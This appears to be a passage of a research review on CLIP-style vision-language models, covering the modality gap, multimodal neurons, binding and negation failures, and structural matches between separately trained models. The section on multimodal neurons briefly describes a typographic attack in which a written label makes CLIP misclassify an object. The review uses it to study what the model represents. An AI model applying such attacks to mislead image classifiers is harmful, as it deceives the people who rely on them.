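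The temperature, which sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss, also matters. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the vectors' original positions. At higher temperatures, it fell as the two groups approached each other. A simulation with six image-text pairs reproduced this pattern only when it included two "mismatched" pairs. These are true pairs that the model gets wrong, because each image lies closer to the other's caption than to its own.

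Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, explain why such errors and a low temperature together favour a gap. Suppose a photograph has two candidate captions, and the wrong one's cosine with the photograph is 0.02 higher. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 2.13. If the model halves every difference between its cosines, that loss falls to 1.31, while the loss on a correct match with a lead of 0.10 rises only from 0.00005 to 0.007. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower the loss on the wrong match by 0.005 but raise it on the correct one by 0.024. So at low temperatures, a model with errors it cannot fix gets a lower loss by bunching the captions together, at a distance from the images.

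Mager and colleagues also trained two *image* encoders, with identical starting settings, on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' mean vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear probe always correctly identified which encoder a vector came from. At high temperatures, the distance was about 0.07 and the probe's accuracy was no better than chance. So a gap can form without two modalities or different starting settings. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, had already reached a similar result and proposed the name "contrastive gap".

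Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text vectors to captions that mention only some of what a photograph shows. The photograph doesn't indicate which things the caption will mention, so the image encoder can match the caption's vector only up to a limit. Once training reaches that limit, it can still lower the loss by moving image vectors away from those of the wrong captions, which pushes the two modalities apart.

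To test this, they made pictures of digits that varied in thickness, colour and other attributes, and changed only how many of these attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with complete captions it closed, even when it started out large. In a second test, on 12 million real image-caption pairs, they removed half or three quarters of each caption, and the gap was smallest for the model trained on the full captions.

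Two theoretical papers disagree about why training leaves a modality gap. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the lowest possible loss has no gap, even if each modality's vectors form a cone. A gap remains if images and texts collapse into different flat subspaces, and they identify this "dimension collapse" as the gap's true origin. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, respond with simulations in which a gap forms even when the vectors start with equal spread in every dimension. In their account, training first flattens the two clusters along the line that joins them. Attraction and repulsion then cancel out along that line, so training matches images with texts in the other directions and leaves the offset unchanged. The two sets of theorems are compatible because Chowers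 and colleagues describe where training actually stops, which can be at a point with a gap and a loss only slightly above the minimum that Yi and colleagues describe.

The initial cones now look like the weakest explanation for the root cause of the gap. A gap formed between encoders with identical starting settings, and a large initial gap closed when captions were complete. Low temperature has strong experimental support, but it seems to produce a gap only when there are errors, and incomplete captions can cause many of them. The digit experiment by Mager and colleagues does not rule out incomplete information as a source of errors, because they randomly cropped each copy and added noise, so one copy could lack details that the other kept. But incomplete information can't be sufficient either, since raising the temperature removed the gap with the same kind of data.

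Images and texts can form separate clusters even when a model uses one encoder for both. Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) found this with *CLIPPO*, a model that receives captions as pictures of text. The clusters overlapped only after the researchers added pairs of consecutive sentences to the training data, so that the model also had to tell texts from one another. When such pairs made up a quarter of the data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.4 to 57.4 per cent.

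### What closing the gap changes

In experiments from 2026, the effect of closing the gap between image and text vectors depended on the task and the method. If the gap kept pictures and words from sharing concepts, closing it should have improved performance on most tasks.

| Source | How they reduced the gap | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowers and colleagues | Moved the text vectors after training | Stability when noise or rephrasing changes the texts | Accuracy with unchanged texts stayed the same |
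| Grassucci and colleagues | Added terms to the training loss | Clustering score, from 13.0 to 23.6 | Finding the matching item, from 74.6% to 70.3% |
| Mager and colleagues | Fine-tuned CLIP at a high temperature | Reading object categories from image vectors, from 18.2 to 70.5 | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 51.9% to 15.5% |
| Mager and colleagues | Fine-tuned CLIP with some wrong pairs from within one modality | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 51.9% to 54.0% | Finding the matching caption stayed at 75.8% |
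| Sharma and Saxena | Subtracted each modality's mean | Zero-shot accuracy, by 2.5 points, and searches of mixed collections | Ordinary image-text search fell slightly |

Grassucci and colleagues explain the difference between the first two kinds of task. Finding the caption of a cat photo requires only the right ranking, which an offset common to all captions doesn't change. Grouping everything about cats into one cluster requires the photos and captions to be close in absolute terms. Searching a mixed collection also requires this, because otherwise the search may rank every text above every image.

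The stability result has a geometric explanation. When CLIP chooses between two labels, a flat boundary divides the images nearer to one from those nearer to the other. A small change in a label's vector tilts the boundary, and images that lie farther away are more likely to end up on the other side. In one example from Chowers and colleagues, CLIP correctly labels a photo as a dog when the texts begin "a photo of a" but as a frog when they begin "photograph of the".

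The size of the remaining gap is a poor guide to what a method has done. When Sharma and Saxena removed the main gap direction entirely and then rescaled the vectors to length 1, zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The rescaling stretches different vectors by different amounts. Comparisons between models can also mislead. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance, but only because larger models tended to have both. After they allowed for such factors, a smaller gap went with better performance.

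These results mostly separate the second meaning of "one space" from the third. A model can match pictures with words despite the gap between image and text vectors, so the gap alone is not evidence against shared concepts. But shifting one set of vectors by an offset to close the gap would make the two sets agree fully only if they had the same arrangement, with dogs in the same position relative to wolves and teapots.

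Schrodi and colleagues tested this by averaging the vectors for each class of object and listing the class's nearest neighbours among the others, once for images and once for texts. They then measured how often the order of classes differed between the two lists. A score of 0 means identical lists, 1 means reversed lists, and two random lists would average 0.5. With about a hundred classes, CLIP and SigLIP both scored close to 0.5. CLIP did better with ten classes, scoring 0.34.

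The measure gives the order of the eightieth and eighty-first neighbours as much weight as that of the first two, so two lists could agree on the closest few classes and still score near 0.5. Even so, the agreement is weak for a supposedly common set of concepts. One reason may be that CLIP's loss contains only cosines between an image and a text, never between two images or two texts, so it does not directly require the two arrangements to agree.

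### A neuron for spiders and an apple called an iPod

Other researchers have looked for shared concepts inside the encoders. In 2005 neuroscientists described a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). A neuron in an artificial network is a number in one of its layers that rises when the input has certain patterns. Some of CLIP's neurons respond in this way to a particular public figure or fictional character. One responds both to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Goh, the lead researcher, says in Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) that a majority of the model's neurons show some of this behaviour.

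A photograph, a drawing and a written name have almost no pixels in common, so a neuron that responds to all three cannot be detecting a shape or a texture. This is good evidence that the image encoder groups inputs by the subject they relate to. It is less direct evidence that pictures and words share a concept, because the image encoder receives the written name as a photograph of letters, and CLIP's text encoder is not involved.

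Captions probably explain why CLIP gives similar vectors to pictures of a thing and pictures of its printed name. People write "spider" under photographs of spiders, and also under pictures of book covers and posters with "spider" printed on them. Training matches both kinds of picture to the same captions, which makes their vectors similar. The text encoder contributes indirectly by supplying the target for both.

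Goh and colleagues also exploited this to make CLIP misclassify images. CLIP classifies a photograph of an apple correctly, but if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, it classifies the picture as an iPod. They call this a typographic attack, and report that even photographs of handwritten text can often fool the model. CLIPPO, which learned language entirely from pictures of text, was no more vulnerable to these attacks than comparable CLIP-style models.

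The attack confirms that the grouping matters to CLIP's output, since a written word can affect the classification as much as the object would, or more. But it is also evidence that the group is not the concept of an iPod. Someone who has that concept knows that a label is not a music player, and can read the label while seeing that the thing underneath is an apple. CLIP's classification does not distinguish the label from the object. The inputs are better described as "pictures that tend to have 'iPod' in the caption", which fits a picture of the printed word very well. Contrastive training optimizes for this kind of co-occurrence, so CLIP's answer is hardly an error by the standard of its training.

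### Directions that serve one modality or both

A concept may correspond to a direction in the space, a particular combination of many coordinates, rather than to a single neuron. To look for such directions, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list of directions and rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as dogs or the colour red. If images and text share concepts in CLIP, the same direction should appear in the sums for both dog photos and captions about dogs.

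In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and other models. Most of the directions they found were active mainly for either images or text, which on a simple reading means that pictures and words don't share most of the concepts in the space.

Their other results complicate that reading. Many of these directions were almost perpendicular to the ones that separate images from texts, and they were poor at telling the two modalities apart, so they do not simply encode "this is a picture". Papadimitriou and colleagues also found pairs of directions that point in similar ways and are active together on matching images and captions. A direction active mostly on images can therefore have a counterpart active mostly on texts.

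CLIP could match pictures with texts even if each had its own direction for a concept, as long as the two directions were close. Two directions 30 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.87, so a photo that uses one could score well with a caption that uses the other. CLIP would then have one representation of dogs for pictures and another for texts, kept close by training, rather than a single representation that both encoders use.

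It is uncertain how much of this picture the autoencoder itself creates. It has to describe each vector with as few directions as possible, and if photos and captions of dogs point slightly different ways, one direction for the photos and another for the captions may do that better than a shared one. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the frequently active directions were stable between training runs, while the rare and specific ones could change drastically.

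### Using CLIP's words to name visual features

These findings matter in practice for researchers who use CLIP's text vectors to name what a vision model has learned. In the basic method, they compare a feature, such as a direction in CLIP's image space, with the text vectors for a long list of words, and name the feature after the word with the highest cosine. SpLiCE (sparse linear concept embeddings) uses a related method to describe whole images, rewriting an image's vector as a sum of a few text vectors. Such methods assume that a nearby text vector stands for the same thing as the feature.

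The modality gap can change which word ranks first. In zero-shot classification, Sharma and Saxena subtracted the same fixed offset from every image vector, along the main gap direction. This changed 27 per cent of the predicted labels, and somewhat more of the changes introduced an error than corrected one. Labels differ slightly in their position along that direction, so the subtraction favours some over others. The same can happen when ranking candidate names for a feature. Chowers and colleagues avoid this by moving the text vectors only in directions along which those vectors do not vary. Anyone naming features should at least say how they handled the gap, and check whether the names stay the same with a different offset and with differently phrased candidates.

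Names for objects are probably more trustworthy than names for anything else. Schrodi and colleagues found that in most CLIP-style models, objects influence the similarity of two images more than attributes such as colour or texture do. This depends on how reliably captions mention something when the picture shows it, not on overall word frequency, since attribute words are more common than object words in a large set of web captions. In the study's artificial dataset, models became biased towards whichever factor the captions always named, and the bias was larger in the image encoder. A feature for a texture that people rarely mention may therefore have no good text vector near it. The method will still return the nearest word, quite possibly the name of an object that usually has that texture.

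Typographic attacks add another ambiguity, since a feature named "spider" might respond to spiders, to the printed word or to both. Instead of picking the nearest text vector, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses steering, which means changing a feature's strength inside a network, and has a language model describe the effect. With either method, the name is a hypothesis that researchers can test on new pictures. For "spider", these should include spiders without any writing, the written word without a spider, and other animals on similar webs. Even a name that passes would identify only one feature, and would not settle which object in a crowded picture the feature belongs to.

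## Whether the space captures who did what to what

Suppose a picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle. The captions "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" contain the same words, but only the first describes the picture. A system that only checks for something orange, something blue, a square and a triangle gives both captions the same score. To tell them apart, it must keep track of which attribute or role belongs to which object, which is called binding.

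Zero-shot classification hardly tests binding, because a label such as "a photo of a dog" names only one thing. High scores on it support premise 2, that matching words and pictures lie close together, but they don't show how much of a caption the match reflects. Researchers call a system that ignores word order a "bag of words", and several groups have tested how close CLIP comes to this.

### Winoground and scores below chance

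Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues released in 2022, has 400 items. Each item has two pictures and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, so that one fits only the first picture and the other fits only the second. The model being tested scores all four pairings of picture and caption.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Picture B | 0.26 | 0.27 |

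A model earns the text score for an item if it picks the right caption for each picture, the image score if it picks the right picture for each caption, and the group score if it does both. The model in the example earns only the text score. It fails on the image score, and therefore on the group score, because picture A has a higher cosine than picture B with both captions.

A model gets the group score when both true pairs score higher than both false pairs. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the true pairs take the top two places in four of them, so chance is 1/6. Chance is 1/4 for the text score and 1/4 for the image score.

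Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, report these percentages for a small version of CLIP and two sizes of SigLIP 2:

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 31.25 | 11.00 | 8.75 |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.25 | 13.25 | 10.75 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 38.75 | 17.00 | 13.25 |

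A perfect bag of words gives both captions the same vector, so whichever picture scores higher with one caption also scores higher with the other, and the group score is zero. Random numbers do better because they differ between the two captions and are sometimes right by luck. We should therefore expect a trained model that is close to a bag of words, but not quite one, to score below chance. The text scores are above chance, which suggests that the vectors do carry some information about word order.

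The image scores are so low because some pictures score higher than others with almost any caption. Miranda and colleagues found an extreme case in another test, BiVLC, which pairs a real photograph with an AI-generated picture of the altered caption. The largest SigLIP 2 model nearly always picked the generated picture, whichever of the two captions it was given. It was right 97.8 per cent of the time with the generated picture's caption, but only 10.9 per cent of the time with the photograph's.

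Some Winoground items require unusual knowledge or the ability to see fine detail, as well as binding. Composition matters in only 171 of the 400 items, according to an earlier analysis. On those 171, CLIP's group score is 9.4 and SigLIP 2's is 11.7, so the other items don't explain the low scores.

The ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark gives a model one picture with a true caption and false ones, which a program made by rearranging words. Its results can mislead because many of the false captions are implausible or badly formed, such as "the sandwich is eating the man", and can be rejected without the picture. SugarCrepe, from 2023, uses a language model to write more plausible false captions, and SugarCrepe++ adds paraphrases of the true one.

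*Long Story Short* (Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) compared models on both kinds of test. One model, trained to reject altered captions, scored about 95 per cent on ARO's two word-order tests but averaged 44.0 on SugarCrepe++, below unmodified CLIP's 53.3. Across models, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated (−0.37), so high scores on ARO are poor evidence of binding.

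### Colours that each encoder binds

CLIP may score near chance on swapped captions because its image and text vectors do not record which colour goes with which shape, or because both record it in forms that the cosine between them does not reflect. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested which explanation is correct in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*.

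One study tested CLIP on three sets of computer-generated scenes, one with simple shapes and two with animals. CLIP had to choose between the true caption and one with the attributes swapped. It was right 56, 51 and 50 per cent of the time on the three sets, where guessing gives 50.

Next they examined each encoder alone. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to read that object's attribute from CLIP's frozen vectors, for instance the colour of the cube in "blue cylinder and red cube". No combination of attribute and object appeared in both training and test, so the probes could not rely on memorised combinations. The probes were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time on images and 99 to 100 per cent on texts.

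Random guessing among eight colours, which would give about 12 per cent, is too low a baseline, because someone who knew only which two colours were in the scene could get 50 per cent. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to represent which attributes were present without tying them to objects. Probes on these encoders' vectors reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for texts, so CLIP's lead is large for images and smaller for texts.

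Another experiment gives independent evidence that CLIP's image encoder captures which colour goes with which shape. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained a single red sphere. Every picture therefore had red objects and spheres in it, and only the combination distinguished the two kinds of picture. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors told them apart with more than 80 per cent accuracy, even with 35 objects in the scene. When CLIP had to distinguish them by matching pictures to captions, its accuracy stayed at chance.

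If both vectors contain the binding, a simple change to one of them might make the cosine reflect it. The researchers multiplied every text vector by a single learned matrix and left both encoders unchanged. They trained the matrix with a contrastive loss, adding captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on the swapped-caption test rose to 95, 97 and 94 per cent.

They also compared the directions that the probes used for images and for texts. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 in the three datasets before the repair, and 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65 afterwards. CLIP had learned which colour goes with which object in both modalities, but the image and text directions for this information were barely aligned.

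CLIP's training does little to reward capturing who did what to what, or which object has which colour. A random batch almost never contains a copy of the correct caption with the colours swapped, so recognising the objects is usually enough to find the right caption.

The repair works less well on real photographs. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, it raised accuracy from 62 to 74 per cent, close to the 75 per cent reached by retraining the whole model on altered captions. It also slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects. Binding in the image vectors also weakens in crowded scenes. The probes' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent with two objects to about 60 per cent with many.

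### Relations that the text vector loses

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. Garg and Shani used annotated photographs to generate captions of up to five sentences of the form "A red cup is on a wooden table." They then changed one colour or spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath". A linear probe trained on the original captions had to predict the new colour or relation from CLIP's vector for the changed caption. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on word counts, a literal bag of words.

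| What changed | Probe on CLIP's text vector | Probe on word counts | Share of the signal that CLIP keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.312 | 0.332 | 94% |
| Spatial relation | 0.070 | 0.372 | 19% |

The middle columns give accuracy minus chance. For spatial relations, CLIP's vector contains much less usable information than a list of the words in the caption.

The two studies measure different things. Garg and Shani examined only the text encoder, and their probe tests which colour a caption now mentions, not which object has that colour. The 94 per cent figure is therefore not evidence for or against binding. The lower figure concerns spatial relations, which Koishigarina and colleagues mostly left aside. The captions also differ in length. When Garg and Shani kept only the changed sentence, CLIP retained 98 per cent of the signal for colour and 52 per cent for spatial relations. Part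 of the loss therefore comes from encoding five sentences in one vector, but CLIP loses about half the signal for the preposition even in a single short sentence.

The text encoder does register the preposition at first. It computes a vector for each piece of the text before it produces one for the whole, and a probe at the position of the relation word scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938. The information disappears when the encoder condenses the caption into a single vector. Averaging the vectors of all the pieces raised the score only from 0.070 to 0.093. Colours survive better, probably because CLIP is trained to match each caption to its picture within a batch, where "red" rules out many pictures and "on" rules out very few.

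To test whether the vector encodes which object is on which, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in each caption, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. The probe was right 57.4 per cent of the time. Word counts alone can only give 50 per cent, because both captions contain the same words. They regard the result as an upper limit on how much word order the vector encodes, because the original captions are usually more plausible than the swapped ones.

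That reading seems too strong. The only sign that "a mat is on a cat" is the swapped version is that it is unlikely. The probe could therefore fail even if the vector recorded the order perfectly, if it could not work out from the vector which arrangements are plausible. A probe that had to identify the object on top, like the ones that identified the colour of the cube, would be a fairer test.

Comparing captions with photographs did not help either. When the spatial relation in a caption was changed, the photograph scored higher with the original caption than with the altered one in only 34 per cent of cases. Yet the same model chose the right caption for 69.3 per cent of the SugarCrepe items that replace a relation, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing but below the 97 per cent that people score. SigLIP did slightly better than CLIP on those items and worse on the spatial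 probe, so a benchmark score can evidently rise without the vector preserving spatial relations any better.

### An argument that no arrangement could work

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem comes from the geometry of the space and that no amount of training could remove it. They consider any model that represents each picture and each text as a single unit-length vector and compares them by cosine similarity. They claim to prove that if such a space represents objects properly, it cannot also represent binding, spatial relations or negation.

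The proof about binding has three steps. A picture of a square and a triangle should lie close to both "square" and "triangle" and far from everything else. The best place for it is halfway between the vectors for the two objects, which is their sum, rescaled to length 1. Next, colouring an object should move its vector only slightly, towards the colour's text vector:

$$i(\text{orange square}) = (1-\delta)\, i(\text{square}) + p\, t(\text{orange})$$

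Here *i* stands for an image vector and *t* for a text vector, while δ is small and *p* sets the size of the shift. Finally, adding an orange square to a blue triangle gives, before rescaling,

$$(1-\delta)\,\big(i(\text{square}) + i(\text{triangle})\big) + p\, t(\text{orange}) + q\, t(\text{blue})$$

A blue square and an orange triangle give exactly the same sum, so the two pictures end up with the same vector.

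Kang and colleagues derive that the vector for a negated phrase such as "no chair" must point in exactly the opposite direction from the vector for "chair". This makes "no chair" and "no penguin" as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", even though most pictures contain neither and so fit both negated phrases.

The proof's weak point is the step from the requirements on the space to the positions of its vectors. The requirements are inequalities, and some are very mild. For binding, the vectors for pictures with exchanged colours need only have a cosine below 1. But the proof places each vector at the optimum of a separate objective, and a vector can satisfy an inequality without being at that optimum. Kang and colleagues do check that adding random noise makes no difference, but a useful binding signal would be systematic.

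Two pictures can be equally close to the word for each shape and still be matched to the right captions. In a space with five coordinates, for square, triangle, orange, blue and "pairing", a picture of an orange square with a blue triangle could have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2) and one of a blue square with an orange triangle (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.2), both rescaled to length 1. If each true caption has the same vector as its picture, both pictures are equally close to "square" and to "triangle", but each has a cosine of 1 with its true caption and 0.98 with the swapped one. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, that difference gives the true caption a probability of 88 per cent when the choice is between the two.

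Negation needs only one coordinate beyond those for the objects. With coordinates for chair, penguin and "absence", let a chair photo be (0.96, 0, 0.28), let "chair" be (1, 0, 0) and let "no chair" be (−0.8, 0, 0.6), and treat penguins the same way. The cosines are then:

| | "chair" | "penguin" | "no chair" | "no penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair photo | 0.96 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.17 |
| Penguin photo | 0 | 0.96 | 0.17 | −0.60 |

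"No chair" and "no penguin" have a cosine of 0.36 with each other, compared with 0 for "chair" and "penguin". This arrangement meets all of the paper's conditions on negation. The paper's spatial example has a similar solution, with a separate coordinate for each location and each relation. The argument shows that adding up the parts, which is one natural way of building the vectors, loses the structure, but not that every way of building them must.

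Koishigarina and colleagues' repair is also evidence against Kang and colleagues' stronger claim that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help, because pictures with exchanged attributes have the same vector. If the vectors were the same, no matrix could have raised accuracy from near chance to 94 per cent or more.

Kang and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of CLIP vectors, and it scored 25.4 per cent on WhatsUp, a test of objects' positions where guessing would score 25 per cent. But this result covers only spatial relations, which other evidence also suggests are harder to recover than colours.

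A single vector can hold only a limited amount of information, though, because its number of coordinates is fixed while the number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of objects in a scene. Kang and colleagues found that a photograph's average cosine with the names of the objects in it falls as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, the names are about as close to pictures of random noise as to the photograph. Like the limit on rank that Uesaka and colleagues describe, this is a matter of degree, and it depends on how crowded the scene is.

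Keeping more than one vector for each image and text helps. Kang and colleagues compute the cosine between every piece of the text and every patch of the image, then feed the resulting table to a small trained network. They also replace the table's rows for words such as "above" and "not" with fixed codes. This raised accuracy on WhatsUp from 30.5 to 63.7 per cent.

Miranda and colleagues use a method that needs no further training. They cut the picture into overlapping crops and the caption into phrases, find the best-matching crop for each phrase, and average the cosine similarities. This raised CLIP's group score from 1.5 to 76.0 on rendered scenes with swapped colours.

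Most of the improvement here comes from the crops. A crop that shows only a red cube contains no other object whose colour could be confused with the cube's. The method helps much less with size, because a cube that fills its crop could be large or small. On the full Winoground test, the method raised SigLIP 2's group score to 13.75 but lowered CLIP's to 6.75.

### Negation

NegBench (2025) tests whether models can handle captions that say what a picture does *not* contain. Kang and colleagues ran several models on two of its picture sets, where guessing gives 25 per cent:

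| | First picture set (COCO) | Second picture set (VOC) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP | 26.3% | 29.7% |
| NegCLIP | 31.4% | 26.5% |
| Kang and colleagues' method | 48.6% | 49.0% |

CLIP handles negation poorly, though better than chance, and SigLIP barely beats chance. NegCLIP, a CLIP-type model fine-tuned on captions with rearranged words, is better at binding but worse than CLIP at negation, so learning to notice word order evidently doesn't teach a model what "not" means. Kang and colleagues also point out that a search engine built on CLIP returns yellow coats for "not a yellow coat".

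The captions are a likely cause of CLIP's trouble with negation. The ideal score for a picture and a text depends on how often people put them together, and people seldom list what a picture lacks. When someone does write "no dogs", the photograph may well show a sign with a dog on it. A model that learned this data perfectly would place "no dogs" close to some pictures of dogs.

### A different way of scoring the same answers

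Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that Winoground's group score misses much of what models can do. They instead count a model as correct if the cosines of the two true pairs add up to more than those of the two false pairs. In the invented example above, the totals are 0.57 and 0.55, so the model passes this test although it fails on the group score. Comparing totals cancels any advantage that one picture has with both captions, and such advantages are a large part of why CLIP scores below chance.

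| | Group score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| SigLIP | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 |
| People | 85.5 | not reported |

Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1's score of 91.38 as the first Winoground result above the human level. They note that a model can also reach this figure under the old scoring method after fine-tuning on the pairings it has just chosen. This fine-tuning adds no new ability, since it only makes the model's individual scores agree with its own pairings.

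The new score assumes that each picture goes with exactly one caption. This leaves only two ways to pair the pictures with the captions, so the score expected from random guessing rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and one clear match determines the other. The human score of 85.5 was calculated under the old method, so comparing it with model results on the new score is uneven.

As a rough correction, we can measure each result as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score. GPT-4.1's 91.38 and the human 85.5 each cover 83 per cent of that distance, while CLIP's 60.00 covers only 20 per cent. GPT-4.1 is also a multimodal language model rather than a pair of encoders with a shared space, so we can't infer from its success what a model like CLIP can do.

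Whether the assumption is fair depends on the question. Removing any advantage one picture has over another makes sense for finding out if the vectors contain *any* information about who did what. But the old image score is closer to the situation of someone who searches a photo collection for "a dog chasing a child", with one caption and thousands of pictures, perhaps none of which fits.

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tune models repeatedly on their own most confident pairings from the test, without seeing the right answers. This raised CLIP's matching score on Winoground to 65.44 and SigLIP's to 72.50. It also helped on SugarCrepe and WhatsUp, where each item has only one picture and the old and new scoring methods give the same result, so the improvement there can't come from the change of method. The improvement fits with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that the encoders hold information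 that the ordinary cosine doesn't use.

### Where each failure comes from

Fine-tuning experiments help separate the effect of the data from that of the vector. Salazar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on long, detailed captions while keeping its loss, architecture and single vector per text. Its average score on SugarCrepe++ rose from 53.3 to 61.8. NegCLIP, which was trained on short captions with rearranged ones as wrong answers, reached 63.7. So better captions and harder wrong answers can each clearly improve the score without changing the form of the vectors.

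Training on long captions does not always help. Two models trained on long synthetic captions and hard-to-spot wrong answers scored below unmodified CLIP. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the captions were poorly written and only loosely matched the pictures, and that the training adjusted too few parameters.

For colours in simple scenes, binding fails mainly because of the loss and its random wrong captions. Both encoders already record which colour belongs to which object, and a matrix trained on harder examples can align their outputs. The same training does not reward capturing spatial relations either, and encoding each caption as a single vector adds to the problem as captions get longer. The single vector is also the most likely reason that binding weakens in images with many objects. Failures on negation probably come mainly from the training data, though nobody has separated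 their causes as carefully.

CLIP scores below chance on Winoground because of the test itself, but that doesn't explain the whole failure. Even under the more generous scoring, CLIP gets 60 per cent, where guessing would get 50. A high cosine similarity is therefore fair evidence that a picture contains the things a caption mentions, but only weak evidence that, say, the dog is chasing the child rather than the other way round.

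## Similar structure in vision and language models trained apart

CLIP's two encoders are trained to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that images and text would have similar structure without that training. A better test compares a language model trained only on text with a vision model trained only on images. If dogs are near wolves and far from teapots in both models' vector spaces, the similarity must come from something the text and images share, or from how researchers measure it.

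Researchers are looking for a structural match, a mapping between two sets of representations that preserves the relations within each. Finding such a match would leave open whether it also makes words refer to things.

### Four ways to compare separate spaces

The cosine between vectors from two separately trained models is meaningless, because the spaces usually have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the number is the same, the coordinates stand for different things.

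One way around this is to fit a linear map. A researcher takes some known pairs, such as the average vector for pictures of dogs and the vector for the word "dog", and finds the matrix that best maps one set to the other. A strict version allows only a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles, while an unrestricted linear map can also stretch and shear the space. If there are more dimensions than pairs, an unrestricted map can usually fit even randomly assigned pairs perfectly, so it has to be tested on words left out of the fitting.

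Researchers can compare two models' similarity matrices without a map between their vector spaces. They calculate how similar each pair of items is within each model, then measure how well the two matrices agree. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how the two models rank the distances, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives more weight to the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Even untrained models can score high. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Networks that process the same input apparently preserve some of its structure whatever their weights are.

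The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Two unrelated models will share some neighbours by chance, especially in a small collection. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers from the two models and report the highest score, which raises the result further.

In blind matching, a program receives the two similarity tables and has to work out, without any known pairs, which row of one belongs to which row of the other. A random assignment gets one item right on average, however many items there are, so a high proportion correct on a handful of items may be luck. If the items are arranged symmetrically, a reversed matching can also fit as well as the correct one.

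### From picture vectors to words

Merullo and colleagues (2023) trained a linear map that turns a vision model's output into part of a language model's prompt. The language model could then produce a relevant caption, according to *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024). So a very simple conversion makes the vision model's information usable. This is weaker evidence that the two models have similar structure, because the map can stretch some directions and flatten others, and a fluent language model can write a decent caption from little more than "dog" and "grass".

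Li and colleagues tested for a structural match more directly by allowing only a rotation between the vision and language spaces. They compared fourteen vision models with fourteen language models, representing each concept by the average vector of its pictures and each word by its average vector over Wikipedia sentences that contain it. They fitted the rotation on 70 per cent of the concepts, applied it to the rest, and looked for the nearest words among 79,059 candidates.

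With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest for 64 per cent of the concepts, compared with 0.15 per cent for random guessing. To test whether the match reflected only how common things are, Li and colleagues also mapped the pictures to only each word's length and frequency. This reached 0.6 per cent.

The single nearest word was right only about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues note that a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class of meanings, so the 64 per cent is mostly evidence of agreement about such classes. Accuracy also varied a great deal between words:

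| Concepts tested, with the best pair of models | Right word among the 100 nearest |
|---|---|
| Words with one meaning | 57.2% |
| Words with four or more meanings | 25.4% |
| Words outside the 100,000 most frequent | 64.0% |
| Words among the 10,000 most frequent | 24.7% |
| Concepts whose pictures are much alike | 70.5% |
| Concepts whose pictures vary widely | 58.4% |

A word with several meanings gets a vector that averages over all of them, while its pictures usually show only one. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, so the effects of frequency and multiple meanings probably overlap. When the pictures for a word vary a lot, which Li and colleagues call dispersion, the average of their image vectors also becomes less specific.

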